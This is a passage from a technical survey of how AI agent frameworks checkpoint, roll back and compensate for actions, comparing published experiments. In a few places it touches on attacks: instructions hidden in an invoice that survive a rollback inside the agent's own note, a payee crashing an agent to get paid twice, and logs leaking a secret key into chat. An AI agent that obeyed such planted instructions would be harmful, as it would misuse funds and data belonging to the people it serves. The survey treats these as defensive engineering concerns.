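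By version 1.2.9, LangGraph's maintainers had fixed two related bugs from the 1.1 series that repeated finished work when a run resumed from a pause. That release still gave the wrong answer on forks, despite the public report. Khan's results don't apply to later releases, where the maintainers may have changed this behaviour.

### Tests of replay engines

Khan also ran the basic workload on DBOS 2.27.0. The test killed the process while it waited for a decision, after DBOS had stored the first step's result. A new process continued the run without repeating that step. A fork that received a different decision followed that decision, and a duplicate decision sent after the run finished changed nothing. DBOS took 2.9 to 5 times as long as LangGraph's checkpoint method to act on a decision.

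The fork result is a clear advantage for DBOS over LangGraph. The crash result is less of an advantage, because LangGraph also recovers correctly when a process dies during a wait. LangGraph repeated effects when a process crashed in the middle of later work and when several processes answered at once, but Khan doesn't report testing DBOS under either condition.

*Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested Temporal more narrowly. It forced a replay of a whole run and found that the effect of a recorded step still happened only once. Neither this test nor the DBOS comparison is independent of Khan, and the DBOS comparison doesn't extend to Restate. The case for replay engines therefore still rests mainly on their design, which gives good reason to expect that they won't repeat a recorded step.

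### Restoring checkpoints from real agent runs

Wu and colleagues tested LangGraph, CrewAI, Hermes, Cline and E2B on 347 benchmark tasks. Of these, 241 came from TerminalBench and involve command-line work such as configuring a system or repairing software. The other 106 came from AgentBench and involve an operating system, a database or a simulated household. An agent using the model DeepSeek-v4 carried out each task once on each of the five systems, for a total of 1,735 runs. The researchers then restored a random checkpoint from each run, using the system's own restore function.

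They looked for five types of failure. A run can show several, so the rates add up to more than 100%.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing internal state | The checkpoint leaves out something inside the agent system that the resumed run needs | The agent remembers checking a file, but a restart has replaced the file with an unchecked version | 67.2% |
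| Inconsistent state | The restored components come from different moments | The conversation contains a passed test, but the files date from before the repair | 28.2% |
| Changed outside world | The restored state relies on outside facts that are no longer true | A restored mailing list includes an employee who has left | 11.4% |
| Divergent replay | The agent repeats work and gets a different result that affects the task | A random selection of tests finds a bug the first time and misses it the second | 67.7% |
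| Forgotten external effect | An effect remains, but the agent has lost its record of it | The agent requests a second password for a cloud service while the first stays active | 2.3% |

The totals hide large differences between the systems. These percentages combine the published counts for both benchmarks, with 347 runs for each system:

| System | Missing internal state | Inconsistent state | Changed outside world | Divergent replay | Forgotten external effect |
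|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 86.5% | 0% | 28.5% | 65.7% | 4.9% |
| CrewAI | 94.5% | 0% | 0% | 79.5% | 2.0% |
| Hermes | 73.2% | 69.2% | 12.7% | 63.4% | 3.2% |
| Cline | 81.8% | 71.8% | 0% | 79.3% | 1.2% |
| E2B | 0% | 0% | 15.9% | 50.4% | 0.3% |

E2B avoided the first two failures because its snapshots copy all the files and memory of the isolated machine at the same moment. A snapshot therefore leaves nothing out, and no part of it is older than another. This required frequent snapshots, which the researchers took after every completed tool call because E2B has no automatic schedule.

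LangGraph and CrewAI save their own state at a single point in time, so it is consistent, but they don't save the files that most of these tasks change. Hermes restores the files but removes only the latest turn of the conversation. Cline lets its user restore files and task history separately, which can leave them at two different points in time. Cline can also restore both together, so its 71.8% figure partly depends on how people use it.

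The differences in the third column are harder to interpret. Wu and colleagues attribute CrewAI's 0% to saving checkpoints at the start of a task, before the agent depends on anything outside. But in describing the setup, they say CrewAI saves after each completed task. They also found 1,357 phrases in the agents' records whose meaning depends on circumstances, including "now" 222 times and "current state" 178 times. If an agent writes "pay the invoices due now" and resumes a week later, the same words cover different invoices. Storing the actual date removes this problem.

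Even with E2B's complete snapshots, replays diverged in half of the runs because the model writes new answers after the restore. The researchers replayed each suspected case three times. If one different result in three was enough to count as divergence, the overall rate of 67.7% corresponds to about a 31% chance of divergence per replay, assuming every run has the same chance. Replays diverged most easily when the restored state left the next action open, for instance by not specifying what a correct result had to include.

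These rates count mismatches, whether or not they cause damage. Wu and colleagues call a piece of state relevant to security if changing it could make the task fail or alter its result. Under that definition, an out-of-date project file counts even if the agent would notice and correct it. The researchers turned 30 of the findings into attacks, all of which worked, but they assumed that the agent was following malicious instructions. The rates apply only after someone has rolled the agent back to a random checkpoint, and they don't measure how often that happens.

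Forgotten external effects were rare because few of the tasks had any. Most changed local files, test databases or a simulated house. The rate could be far higher than 2.3% for an agent that pays invoices all day. The researchers' manual check also found that their method missed one in ten failures of this type, so these runs probably had about 44, not 40.

### What each kind of test can find

Khan found that LangGraph continues from its saved state and decides consistently which tasks to run again. Wu and colleagues found missing state in 86.5% of its runs and divergent replays in 65.7%. These findings can both be right because Khan's properties cover only the state that LangGraph itself saves and its choice of tasks to repeat, not the project files or what a model writes when a task runs again.

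A scripted fault can occur within a window of a few milliseconds that a fault in an ordinary run would almost never hit, and it leaves little doubt about the cause of any resulting failure. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues for testing at such moments instead of stopping a worker only at a clean boundary. Its argument draws on five studies of recovery testing in databases, file systems and cluster managers. None of the five examined agent frameworks, so their methods apply to agents better than their measured results do.

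But a scripted test finds only the kinds of fault its author thought of. Khan's ten duplicates in ten repetitions also don't show how often two workers receive the same approval.

Agent runs can reveal mismatches even in tasks that weren't written to provoke them, but the results depend more on judgement. Wu and colleagues used other agents to reconstruct each run and decide which changes mattered, then checked those decisions by hand. Their runs were also unlikely to reveal LangGraph's fault with simultaneous approvals, because the researchers restored one checkpoint for one agent at a time. Tests of *Atomix* (2026), a system that adds transactions to agents' tool calls, had a similar limit. Its runs on real benchmark tasks were mostly sequential, so its developers used an artificial workload to test competition between agents.

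Khan also ran three tests with real models, with 80 runs each. Two repeated scripted tests of LangGraph. The wrong answer on forks appeared in every run, but there were no failures in the test of an approved tool call, which LangGraph had also passed without a model. The third test had no scripted version yet. It restored a saved session in the OpenAI Agents SDK, which is not among the five frameworks compared, and the agent never repeated its charge. Each model had 40 runs per test, so a true failure rate of up to 9% could have gone unnoticed in the two tests without failures.

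### Paying first or recording first

Because so few benchmark tasks had external effects, Wu and colleagues built 96 workflows that did: 30 made payments, 31 sent messages and 35 created or changed resources such as online accounts or servers. Each workflow had two versions. One carried out the action and then recorded it as done, and the other recorded it first. They interrupted every run between the two steps and resumed it from the latest checkpoint. A run failed if it repeated the action or never carried it out.

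| Action | Workflows | Failures when acting first | Failures when recording first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | 30 | 28 | 29 |
| Message | 31 | 29 | 30 |
| Resource change | 35 | 33 | 34 |
| Total | 96 | 90 (93.8%) | 93 (96.9%) |

The results closely match the argument that neither order is safe without help from the outside service. The paper doesn't explain why six runs in one order and three in the other didn't fail, and it doesn't name the framework. The small difference between the two totals is no reason to prefer acting first. A company should choose the order whose mistake does less harm, and a missing reminder email is usually easier to put right than a second payment.

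The high percentages apply only to crashes inside the gap. Suppose a payment agent takes 0.2 seconds to record a transfer after the bank makes it, and its process crashes once a day at a random time. The chance that a given payment is in that gap during a crash is 0.2/86,400, or one in 432,000. A company making 10,000 payments a day would see about one such crash every 43 days. The estimate doesn't hold if someone can cause the crash on purpose, as the dishonest payee does in the ACRFence attack.

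## Experiments in rewinding an agent and its workspace

Many mismatches in the fault tests arose because a checkpoint left out part of the agent's machine or combined parts from different moments. Several research prototypes try to fix this. Some restore an agent after a crash, and others let it abandon a failed attempt and retry from an earlier point. All of them work inside the recovery boundary, on the conversation, files, running programs and their memory.

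### How a snapshot works

A process snapshot copies a running program. CRIU, an open-source Linux tool, freezes the program, saves its memory, open files and position in the code to disk, and can later rebuild the program from that copy. A virtual-machine snapshot, the kind E2B takes, pauses a whole simulated computer and saves everything on it, including a lot of data unrelated to the agent.

Copy-on-write avoids most of the copying. After a checkpoint, the system keeps the existing data read-only, shares it between the old state and the new one, and copies a block only when the agent changes it. If an agent edits one 4 KB block in a 1 GB workspace, a full copy writes 1 GB and copy-on-write writes 4 KB.

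*DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) found that each step a coding agent took changed, on average, about 0.005% of the file data and 12.2% of the program memory. Saving memory is therefore the more demanding part of a snapshot. *Crab* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) found that a file snapshot took at most about 22 milliseconds, while saving 64 programs of 1 GB each at the same time took 47 seconds.

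The parts of a snapshot also have to match. If the restored conversation is older than the files, the agent may repeat an edit, as in the earlier spreadsheet example. Similarly, a program that loaded a file before a rollback may keep using contents that are no longer on the disk.

DeltaBox therefore takes its checkpoints between actions, when no file is half-written. During a restore, it switches the files before letting the program continue. A checkpoint becomes available only when both parts are complete, so a crash during saving can't leave a mismatched pair.

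### Crab and recovery after a crash

Crab is for servers that run many agents at once. It sits between each agent and its model and works as follows:

1. The agent finishes its commands and sends the next request to the model. Crab takes this as the end of a turn and forwards the request.
2. While the model is working, Crab checks whether any files, running programs or program memory have changed since the last checkpoint.
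3. It saves the files, the programs, both or neither.
4. If the model's answer arrives first, Crab holds it back until the checkpoint is complete.

Crab saved nothing in 70% to 87% of turns, depending on the agent. It looks at actual changes because a command such as `python script.py` doesn't show what the script does. In a manual check of 2,063 turns, it missed no changes and reported a file change in 2.3% of the turns that had none. Saving at fixed intervals is simpler. Inspect, an evaluation tool from the UK's AI Security Institute, can save a checkpoint every three turns, for example, but a crash may then lose up to three turns of work.

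When only one part has changed, Crab pairs the new copy of that part with the latest copy of the other, which is still current. This produces a version history like that of a version-control system, and an operator can return to any version.

To test recovery, the researchers took 100 tasks that each agent had already solved, replayed the recorded model answers and caused one crash at a random point. The table shows how many runs still met the benchmark's criteria. SWE-bench consists of bug reports from real software projects.

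| What the system restored | Claude Code on TerminalBench | iFlow on TerminalBench | SWE-agent on SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 13% | 8% | 9% |
| Conversation and files | 28% | 42% | 100% |
| Conversation, files and programs (Crab) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Restoring the files was enough on SWE-bench because a bug fix consists of changed files. Many TerminalBench tasks, however, need a program such as a server to keep running. An invoice agent that only edits a spreadsheet and calls outside services may not need process snapshots.

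Replaying recorded answers tests whether the restored machine is correct, but it gives the model no chance to notice and repair a problem. In a smaller test with 50 tasks and a live model, 28% succeeded when only the conversation was restored, compared with 6% under replay. When the files were restored too, the live model did worse than replay (34% compared with 48%), partly because its attempted repairs disrupted the run further.

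With Crab, runs that crashed once took at most 1.9% longer than runs with no crash and no checkpoints. Saving everything after every turn also allowed correct recovery, but with 96 agents on one server, TerminalBench tasks took up to 3.78 times as long.

If an agent runs outside the sandbox and a crash interrupts one of its commands, Crab restores the last checkpoint and sends the command again. This is safe for local work, because the restore undoes the first attempt's changes to the files. But if the command had already paid a supplier, the second attempt pays again unless the bank recognises the duplicate.

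### DeltaBox and fast branching

DeltaBox is for agents that try many paths and constantly return to earlier points, as in tree search and training by trial and error. It keeps files in layers. A checkpoint freezes the top layer and puts an empty one above it, and a rollback switches to an earlier stack of layers. For memory, DeltaBox makes a paused copy of the agent's program that shares memory with the original until one of them changes something. A restore starts a new copy from the paused one. DeltaBox also saves a CRIU image in the background, in case it has to delete the paused copy to free memory.

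Dong and colleagues replayed recorded searches on SWE-bench tasks and measured these average times:

| System | Checkpoint | Restore |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaBox | 10.8 ms | 1.9 ms |
| DeltaBox, after deleting the paused copy | – | 9.3 ms |
| CubeSandbox | 840 ms | 644 ms |
| E2B, run on the researchers' own server | 1,072 ms | 425 ms |

Without process snapshots, it took 14.2 seconds to restore the files, restart the agent and repeat its earlier actions. DeltaBox takes its checkpoints while the agent waits for the model, so they add no delay. Saving and restoring accounted for 41.5% of the running time on E2B and 46.3% on CubeSandbox, but only 1% to 2% on DeltaBox.

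The paused copies use memory, and without a limit, memory use grew 4.7-fold within 28 checkpoints. DeltaBox can save space by skipping the process snapshot after any command on a list of harmless commands, such as `grep` and `cat`. This applied to 77% of checkpoints. The option is off by default because restoring one of those checkpoints means running the commands again.

There is less evidence for DeltaBox's correctness than for its speed. Its file system passed all 61 checks, but the researchers, unlike those in the Crab study, didn't test whether agents still completed their tasks after a restore. DeltaBox also leaves out files outside the task's project folder. The two systems' times aren't directly comparable because they come from different machines and workloads. DAPLab's *StateFork* (2026), from Columbia University, offers a common interface that would let researchers run the same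 agent on different snapshot systems.

### AgentRewind and the second attempt

Even with a fast restore, an agent has to decide when to go back and what to do differently. AgentRewind gives the agent two extra tools for this. One lists earlier points in the run, and the other returns to a chosen point. To use the second, the agent has to write a note about the failed attempt, such as which assumption was wrong. AgentRewind then restores the conversation and the workspace files to that point, but not running programs, and adds the note to the conversation.

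*AgentRewind* tests this on MettleBench, a set of 82 engineering tasks built for the study from five existing benchmarks. Each task has 5 to 12 requirements, which the agent can't see as a checklist. When the agent submits its work, a program checks the requirements in order and describes the first one that fails. A run ends when all the requirements are met or when five submissions in a row fail on the same one. There is no limit on steps, time or tokens.

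The researchers compared four strategies, with three runs per task:

| Strategy | What happens after a failed submission | Success with GPT-5.4 | Success with GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | The agent keeps working from its current state | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| Restart with experiences | The agent starts from scratch with a record of earlier failures | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| Safety review | The agent continues, while a small model blocks actions it judges unsafe | 34.1% | 36.2% |
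| AgentRewind | The agent continues or returns to an earlier point | 87.8% | 51.2% |

One task shows the advantage of undoing a mistake without losing earlier work. The agent had to repair an astronomy library and then catalogue a set of image files, including six deliberately damaged ones that had to stay unchanged. Under Continue, the agent repaired the library but ran the catalogue program in the wrong mode, which overwrote the damaged files, and it never recreated them exactly. Restarting restored the files but discarded the repairs, and all 26 restarts failed. With AgentRewind, the agent made the same mistake, went back to just before the catalogue step and used the correct mode. It kept the repairs and met all ten requirements.

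In a second experiment, the researchers continued each of 50 failed runs from the same point with and without rewinding. The agent completed 15 tasks with rewinding and four without it. AgentRewind also beat Continue by 15.8 to 25.6 percentage points in three agent programs that used GPT-5.4.

The paper measures the length of runs in model and tool calls but gives no cost in tokens or money. AgentRewind takes the steps before the chosen point from the log, which avoids paying for them again. However, it discards the work after that point and makes extra calls to choose the point and write the note, so it is unclear whether a company would get better results from AgentRewind or from spending the same money on a stronger model.

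### Keeping the lesson of a failed attempt

A complete rollback erases the agent's knowledge of why it failed. The restored agent has the same conversation and the same files as before, so it is likely to make the same mistake. The researchers measured this by removing one part of AgentRewind at a time:

| Version | Success with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|
| Full AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| Conversation not restored | 65.9% |
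| No note about the failed attempt | 51.2% |
| Files not restored | 43.9% |

Continue, which does no rewinding, reached 62.2%. Rewinding without the note, or without the files, scored lower. Leaving the whole failed attempt in the conversation also did much worse than replacing it with a short note.

The agent that just failed writes the note, so its diagnosis may be wrong, and a wrong diagnosis stays in the conversation because the notes accumulate. If instructions hidden in an invoice caused the failure, the agent may also copy them into the note, where they survive the rollback. It would be safer for the operator to write the note after an attack.

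*Generator-Assistant Stepwise Rollback Framework for Large Language Model Agent* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier system, GA-Rollback, in which a second model decides whether to roll back. This assistant model reviews the agent's actions and looks for the earliest mistake. If it finds one, the system resets the environment, repeats the actions before the mistake and adds the assistant's feedback to the prompt. The system ignores feedback when the assistant's average token probability is below 0.93, because unnecessary rollbacks also do harm.

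With the model Qwen2.5-14B, GA-Rollback solved an average of 48.8% of tasks across an arithmetic game, a simulated household and a simulated shop. Reflexion, which makes a second attempt at the whole task using notes from the first, solved 50.1%, and the two together solved 53.8%. Going back a few steps was therefore no better than starting over with notes, but combining the two methods solved more tasks than either did alone. GA-Rollback restores state by repeating earlier actions, which suits only environments like these. If one of those actions is a payment, any rollback to a point after it would make the payment again.

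*WebRollback* (2025) lets a web-browsing agent decide when to return to an earlier page. The agent returns by reopening the page's address, which is enough to abandon an unsuccessful search but doesn't cancel an order. The paper acknowledges that some changes on real websites can't be reversed.

### Replaying part of a run to find a cause

Developers can also use recorded runs to find out why an agent failed. Suppose the invoice agent read $50 as $500, and a developer thinks a clearer prompt would have prevented the error. If the developer runs the whole agent again, it may take different steps before it reads the amount. With selective replay, the developer keeps the first k recorded steps fixed, changes one prompt or rule, and runs the rest live.

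*AgentSPEX* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) builds this into a system for writing agent workflows as text files. The system records each step's model answers, tool results and conversation. The developer edits a later step and chooses how many steps to load from the record. The system then runs the remaining steps live, calling the model and the tools again. These live steps need a simulated bank so that the experiment doesn't send the supplier a real payment.

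If the recorded steps also used the prompt that the developer changed, the test doesn't show how the change would have affected those steps. The agent might never have reached step k under the new prompt. To find out, the developer has to start the live part at the first step the change affects.

The files also have to match step k, because a recorded result such as "file created" doesn't create the file. AgentRewind uses Git, a version-control system, to save the files after every model call and tool call in a separate repository outside the workspace. Each log entry identifies the saved versions from before and after the call. Each rewind starts a new log that identifies the run it came from and the step where it branched off. AgentRewind was designed for recovery, but a developer could use the same records to compare the files in two branches.

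AgentRewind's snapshots have gaps that matter for such comparisons. They leave out caches and files that contain passwords. If the workspace is a Git repository, they restore its files but not its commit history.

### How many repetitions a comparison needs

If the agent fails with the old prompt and succeeds with the new one, the difference may be chance. AgentRewind tested each of 656 combinations of task, strategy and model three times at temperature zero. In 166 of them, the three runs didn't all end the same way. Each run either succeeds or fails, so when the three disagree, two of the three possible pairs differ. Two runs with nothing changed between them therefore ended differently about 17% of the time (166/656 × 2/3). Keeping the first k steps fixed should reduce this, but there is no measurement of how much.

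The recorded failure is also a poor basis for comparison, because the developer chose that run for having failed. A fair test runs both prompts live from step k, several times each. If every run with the old prompt fails and every run with the new one succeeds, four runs of each are enough to meet the usual 5% standard. If the prompt made no difference, four successes and four failures would divide completely by prompt in only 2 of 70 possible arrangements, or about 3%. With three runs of each, the figure is 2 of 20, or 10%.

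Most changes have smaller effects. If the success rates are p₁ and p₂, a standard approximation for the number of runs needed with each prompt is

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level. If the old prompt succeeds half the time, the numbers are:

| Success rate with the new prompt | Runs needed with each prompt |
|---|---|
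| 90% | about 17 |
| 70% | about 90 |
| 60% | about 385 |

With GPT-5.4 mini, AgentRewind succeeded 8.1 percentage points more often than restarting with experiences, over 82 tasks with three runs each. This difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, although the differences in the other 11 comparisons in the same analysis were.

### Whether the gains carry over to work with external effects

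AgentRewind's advantage over Continue was smaller on a benchmark that the researchers didn't build. On the 89 tasks of TerminalBench 2.0, AgentRewind succeeded in 83.1% and Continue in 78.7%, a difference of about four tasks. On MettleBench, which the researchers built, the gap was 25.6 percentage points. Many MettleBench tasks involve operations that are hard to undo by ordinary means, such as deleting a database column, so rewinding has more to repair, though every task can be solved without it.

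In the benchmark, the agent also learns immediately when something is wrong. When the company's invoice agent pays $500 instead of $50, the bank reports success, and the error may go unnoticed until someone checks the accounts weeks later. *AgentRewind* lists this dependence on outside checks as a limitation.

Retries are harmless on these benchmarks because a reset removes everything the failed attempt did, but attempts with external effects can leave something behind. If the agent in the astronomy task had emailed a colleague once per attempt, it would have sent 26 emails over 26 restarts. AgentRewind doesn't repeat outside calls from before the chosen point, but calls from the abandoned part have already happened, and the agent may make them again. The agent's own note might mention those earlier calls, but isn't guaranteed to. The log that Zheng and colleagues propose in ACRFence would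 be more dependable because it keeps a record of irreversible calls outside the agent, where a rollback doesn't erase it.

The results therefore probably carry over to the part of a job before its first external effect. The invoice agent could read an unclear invoice, search old contracts, make a mistake and rewind as often as needed, as long as it has not yet paid or written to anyone. A developer can make this part longer by having the agent prepare everything before it takes any external action. None of these experiments tested rewinding past a real payment or message.

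## Experiments in reversing effects outside the agent's machine

If the invoice agent pays the wrong amount, the company needs a compensation, such as a refund. Database researchers developed a scheme for organising compensations in the 1980s, and several agent prototypes now build on it. The clearest successes so far, though, come from delaying an external effect until the agent's work passes its checks.

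### Sagas

Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, wanted to stop long database transactions from holding up short ones. A transaction that runs for hours keeps hold of the data it uses, and everyone else has to wait. They proposed splitting it into a sequence of short transactions, T₁ to Tₙ, which they called a saga. Every step except the last has a compensation, C₁ to Cₙ₋₁. The system then guarantees one of two outcomes:

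- Every step succeeds: T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ.
- The saga stops after step j, and the system compensates for the finished steps in reverse order: T₁, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₁.

The last step needs no compensation because the saga is complete as soon as that step succeeds. The invoice run could look like this:

| Step | Compensation |
|---|---|
| T₁: read and check the invoice | C₁: nothing to do |
| T₂: ask the manager for approval | C₂: tell the manager that the payment is off |
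| T₃: pay $500 | C₃: get a refund from the supplier |
| T₄: fetch the receipt | C₄: mark the receipt as void |
| T₅: record the payment in the books | – |

Suppose the model misread $50 as $500, and the accounting program rejects the entry at T₅ because it doesn't match the order. The run is then T₁, T₂, T₃, T₄, C₄, C₃, C₂, C₁. If every step succeeds, the company has its $500 back, but the bank statement shows two transfers and the manager has received two messages.

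The supplier may also refuse the refund. The run then stops after C₄ with the money gone, which is neither of the two promised outcomes. The guarantee holds only if every compensation eventually succeeds. A database can usually ensure this for its own data by retrying, but retrying cannot force a supplier to pay, so at some point a person has to take over. The refund request is also an external effect, so it needs its own idempotency key in case a crash interrupts it.

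The risk that at least one compensation fails grows with the number of compensations. If an AI travel agent has to cancel three bookings and each cancellation works 95% of the time, independently of the others, all three work only 86% of the time.

Even a successful refund may come too late, because other people can see and act on the effect of each step before the saga ends. If the supplier sees $500 arrive and ships ten boxes of paper instead of one, the refund returns the money, but the nine unwanted boxes have already shipped. The saga has no compensation for them because shipping them wasn't one of its steps.

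Reordering the steps avoids some of this. The company could compare the invoice with the order before paying, so that the mismatch stops the run before there is anything to refund. Only steps that the program can retry until they succeed, such as fetching the receipt, would come after the payment. Reordering doesn't help if someone discovers weeks later that the amount was wrong.

### Four kinds of external effect

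The right place for approvals and checkpoints depends on how much a company can do about an effect. In the table, "commit" means to make an action final.

| What the company can do | Example | Where approval belongs | Where a checkpoint belongs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the effect back until the run commits | An email waiting in an outbox | Just before release, when a person can see everything that is waiting | Before the release, and again after it |
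| Reverse it exactly | A changed phone number in an online customer database | Usually nowhere | Before the change, with the old number |
| Offset it | A hotel booking with a cancellation fee | Before the booking, if the possible loss exceeds a set limit | Right after the booking, with the reference needed to cancel it |
| Not undo it at all | A password posted on a public website | Before the action, every time | Before the action, and again after it |

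The agent should ask for approval at the last point where a "no" can still prevent the damage. If it asked about every phone number, the manager would mostly learn to click "yes". After an irreversible effect, the agent needs a new checkpoint that includes what it did.

The same action can move from one row to another over time. The company can hold back an email before it goes out but can't undo it afterward. A hotel may cancel a booking for free until Friday but keep the first night's price if the cancellation comes on Saturday or later. The phone number can be changed back, but a colleague may already have called the wrong one.

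Holding an action back also prevents the agent from using its result. An agent rarely needs a result from sending an email, so a note that the message is queued is enough. But the invoice agent can't fetch the receipt until the payment goes through, so its run has to commit at the payment and treat the remaining steps as a separate transaction.

### From undo to delayed release

*GoEX* (2024), an early design for agents, let a model act and a person check the result afterwards. It offered an undo function and ways to confine the damage. *SagaLLM* (2025) added compensations to plans made by several cooperating agents, along with independent checks of the agents' work. STRATUS (2025) has a safety property called transactional no-regression, which *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a literature review, counts as a rollback mechanism. The review found that the evidence for other agent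 reliability practices comes mainly from code repositories and testbeds, and it found only one production study of agent applications.

*Atomix* combines compensation with delayed release. For each tool, a developer writes an adapter, a short piece of code that specifies which data the tool touches, what kind of effect it has and how to compensate for it. The paper's example is an agent that books a holiday:

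1. The agent reserves a flight, a hotel and a car. All three can be cancelled, so Atomix makes the reservations immediately and passes on the real confirmations.
2. The agent sends a confirmation email. Atomix holds it and tells the agent that it is queued.
3. When all the calls have returned, the program that runs the agent closes the transaction, and Atomix accepts no further actions in it.
4. Atomix waits until no earlier work on the same bookings can still arrive. It also checks that nothing the agent read has changed in the meantime.
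5. If everything is in order, Atomix sends the email and treats the reservations as final. If a reservation has failed, it discards the email and cancels the others in reverse order.

The researchers tested this on customer service tasks in τ-bench's simulated shop, using the model GPT-4.1, and made tool calls fail at random. A run counted as clean only if the agent completed the task and left no duplicate or stray effects. Each figure comes from 30 runs:

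| Method | 10% of calls fail | 30% of calls fail | About 12% fail, in bursts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 73% | 57% | 67% |
| Checkpoint and replay | 63% | 53% | 57% |
| Saga | 37% | 7% | 43% |
| No protection | 27% | 0% | 60% |

Sagas did worst when every fault struck after the tool had acted but before the agent received the answer, achieving 43% against 63% for Atomix. When the only fault was that calls arrived twice, sagas did slightly better than Atomix, with 70% against 67%.

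Atomix's lead over an unprotected agent depends heavily on the pattern of faults. At a 30% failure rate, Atomix had 17 clean runs and the unprotected agent had none, but when faults came in bursts, Atomix had 20 and the unprotected agent had 18. Real outages often come in bursts, so the 30% results probably overstate the benefit. Atomix and checkpoint replay, which had 16 clean runs, are statistically tied at 30%. The researchers wrote their own simplified versions of the competing methods inside one test program, so the saga figures aren't measurements of Temporal or any other product.

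The evidence for holding back emails is stronger. In a separate test, the researchers set up 500 runs in which a problem such as a failed tool, a timeout or out-of-date information should have made the agent abandon its work without sending a message.

| Method | Emails sent by mistake, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| Atomix | 0 |
| Try-confirm-cancel | 0 |
| Checkpoint and replay | 200 |
| Saga | 400 |
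| No protection | 500 |

Sagas failed because no compensation can unsend an email. Try-confirm-cancel, in which a tool first prepares an action and later confirms or cancels it, was as safe as Atomix but needed about 50 lines of code per tool, compared with Atomix's 17. In a matching set of runs where the emails should have been sent, every method sent all 500.

Atomix can hold back several actions, but it can't release them all at once. If a transaction ends with a payment and an email, one has to go out before the other. If the payment goes through and the email keeps failing, Atomix can only report that half of the work is done. Atomix also doesn't check whether an action is sensible, so it would pay $500 on a $50 invoice unless someone added a check for that. In one test, it committed all 22 transactions that broke the task's own rules, and it stopped them only after the researchers added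 a check for those rules.

### Checking the whole task before release

A program can detect some mistakes only by checking several actions together. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that investigates an outage by reading log files, summarising them and preparing a message to the team's chat channel. Each call looks routine, but the logs contain a secret access key, and the summary posted to the channel may include it.

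Cordon lets the agent work on a copy of the files and holds outgoing actions in an outbox. It records which results the agent derived from which, so it can trace an outgoing message back to the logs it came from even if the wording has changed. When the task is ready to commit, Cordon checks the whole chain of results, then either releases the actions or discards them along with the file changes.

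Chen and colleagues used DeepSeek-V4-Pro to run 45 workflows that each led to a forbidden action. An unprotected agent carried out all 45 actions. Defences modelled on existing products, such as tool permissions and output filters, stopped 14 and detected another five too late. Cordon stopped all 45. The researchers built the workflows around five kinds of risk that their own rules address, so the result shows that the rules work as designed, but not how many unforeseen attacks Cordon would stop.

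Cordon caused little disruption to ordinary work. On a subset of τ-bench, agents solved 90.0% of the tasks with it and 87.5% without it. The risky workflows took 5.8 seconds longer on average when they included an approval that was always granted, counting the wait for that approval. A busy manager would take far longer to respond, so a company's delay will depend mostly on how quickly its managers do so.

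All 15 rollback trials in the same study restored the local workspace correctly, but none tested reversing an action that had already left the outbox. Cordon stores the information needed to compensate for such actions later. After a crash, it resends an action that may already have gone out only if it has evidence that the first attempt failed. Like AWS's at-most-once setting, this can leave an invoice unpaid until somebody investigates.

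### When others have already used the result

A rollback can also harm work that depends on the step being undone. *DART* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheduling assistant with two subtasks. The first proposes meeting times based on three people's calendars, and the second picks a time and sends the invitations. The first subtask then turns out to have used an outdated calendar. If the system repeats only that subtask, the new list may not include the time in the invitations.

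DART therefore records what each subtask reads and writes. Let W(p) be everything that subtask p wrote and R(q) everything that subtask q read. Then q depends on p if

W(p) ∩ R(q) ≠ ∅,

meaning that q read at least one item p wrote. DART refuses to roll back p in two cases: when a committed subtask depends on it, and when the rollback would cross an effect that the developer has ruled out repeating. Otherwise, it restores the latest permitted checkpoint within the failed subtask.

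Yang and colleagues argue that any safe system must refuse in the first case unless it also rolls back, invalidates or compensates for the dependent work, much as the receiver of a message must roll back with its sender. In the invoice run, the payment depends on the amount that the first step read, so the agent can't correct the amount and leave the payment as it is.

The rule can be too strict. If q read a whole list but used only one line, DART blocks a rollback that would have changed a different line.

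In tests on route planning, scheduling and fault diagnosis, DART recovered in all 21 cases in which the agent had already made some progress final, repeating a median of one or two steps. Restarting the failed subtask from the beginning never worked, and repeating the whole task took a median of 16.5 to 29 steps, depending on the application.

In a wider check of 47 rollback decisions, DART allowed 35 and refused 12, seven to avoid repeating an effect and five to protect dependent work. The researchers found no unsafe approvals or unnecessary refusals, but they judged this by specifications they had written themselves, without independent reviewers. Zero failures in 35 approvals is also compatible with a true failure rate of about 8%.

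When DART refuses a rollback, it repeats the whole task, which Yang and colleagues call safe but wasteful. Repeating the task is often wrong for an agent with external effects, since restarting the scheduling task would send a second set of invitations. In such cases, a refusal should lead to running a compensating action or handing the task to a person. DART also reacts only to visible failures such as errors and timeouts, so it would miss a misread amount.

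### Who writes the compensation

A compensation written by a developer does the same thing every time, and the company can test it in advance. The work per tool is modest. The *Atomix* prototype has 20 adapters that average 17 lines each. In the DART study, one author who had not written the original program prepared the rollback rules for the scheduling application in 27 minutes, though this was a single session.

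An agent with a browser can reach far more services than any developer will write adapters for. An adapter for "reserve hotel" can undo the reservation by calling "cancel hotel", but a click on a website could do almost anything, so Atomix's adapter for web browsing has no general compensation.

Developers also make mistakes, and the Atomix researchers measured what happens when they do. They put one kind of error at a time into the adapters and ran 200 trials with each:

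| Error in the adapter | Result in 200 trials |
|---|---|
| Lists more data than the tool touches | No harm |
| Lists less data than the tool touches | 66 conflicting changes |
| Gives the wrong kind of effect | 17 irreversible effects released by mistake |
| Has no compensation | 35 irreversible effects released by mistake, with a warning |

These figures show how much harm an error does once it is there. They don't show how often developers make one.

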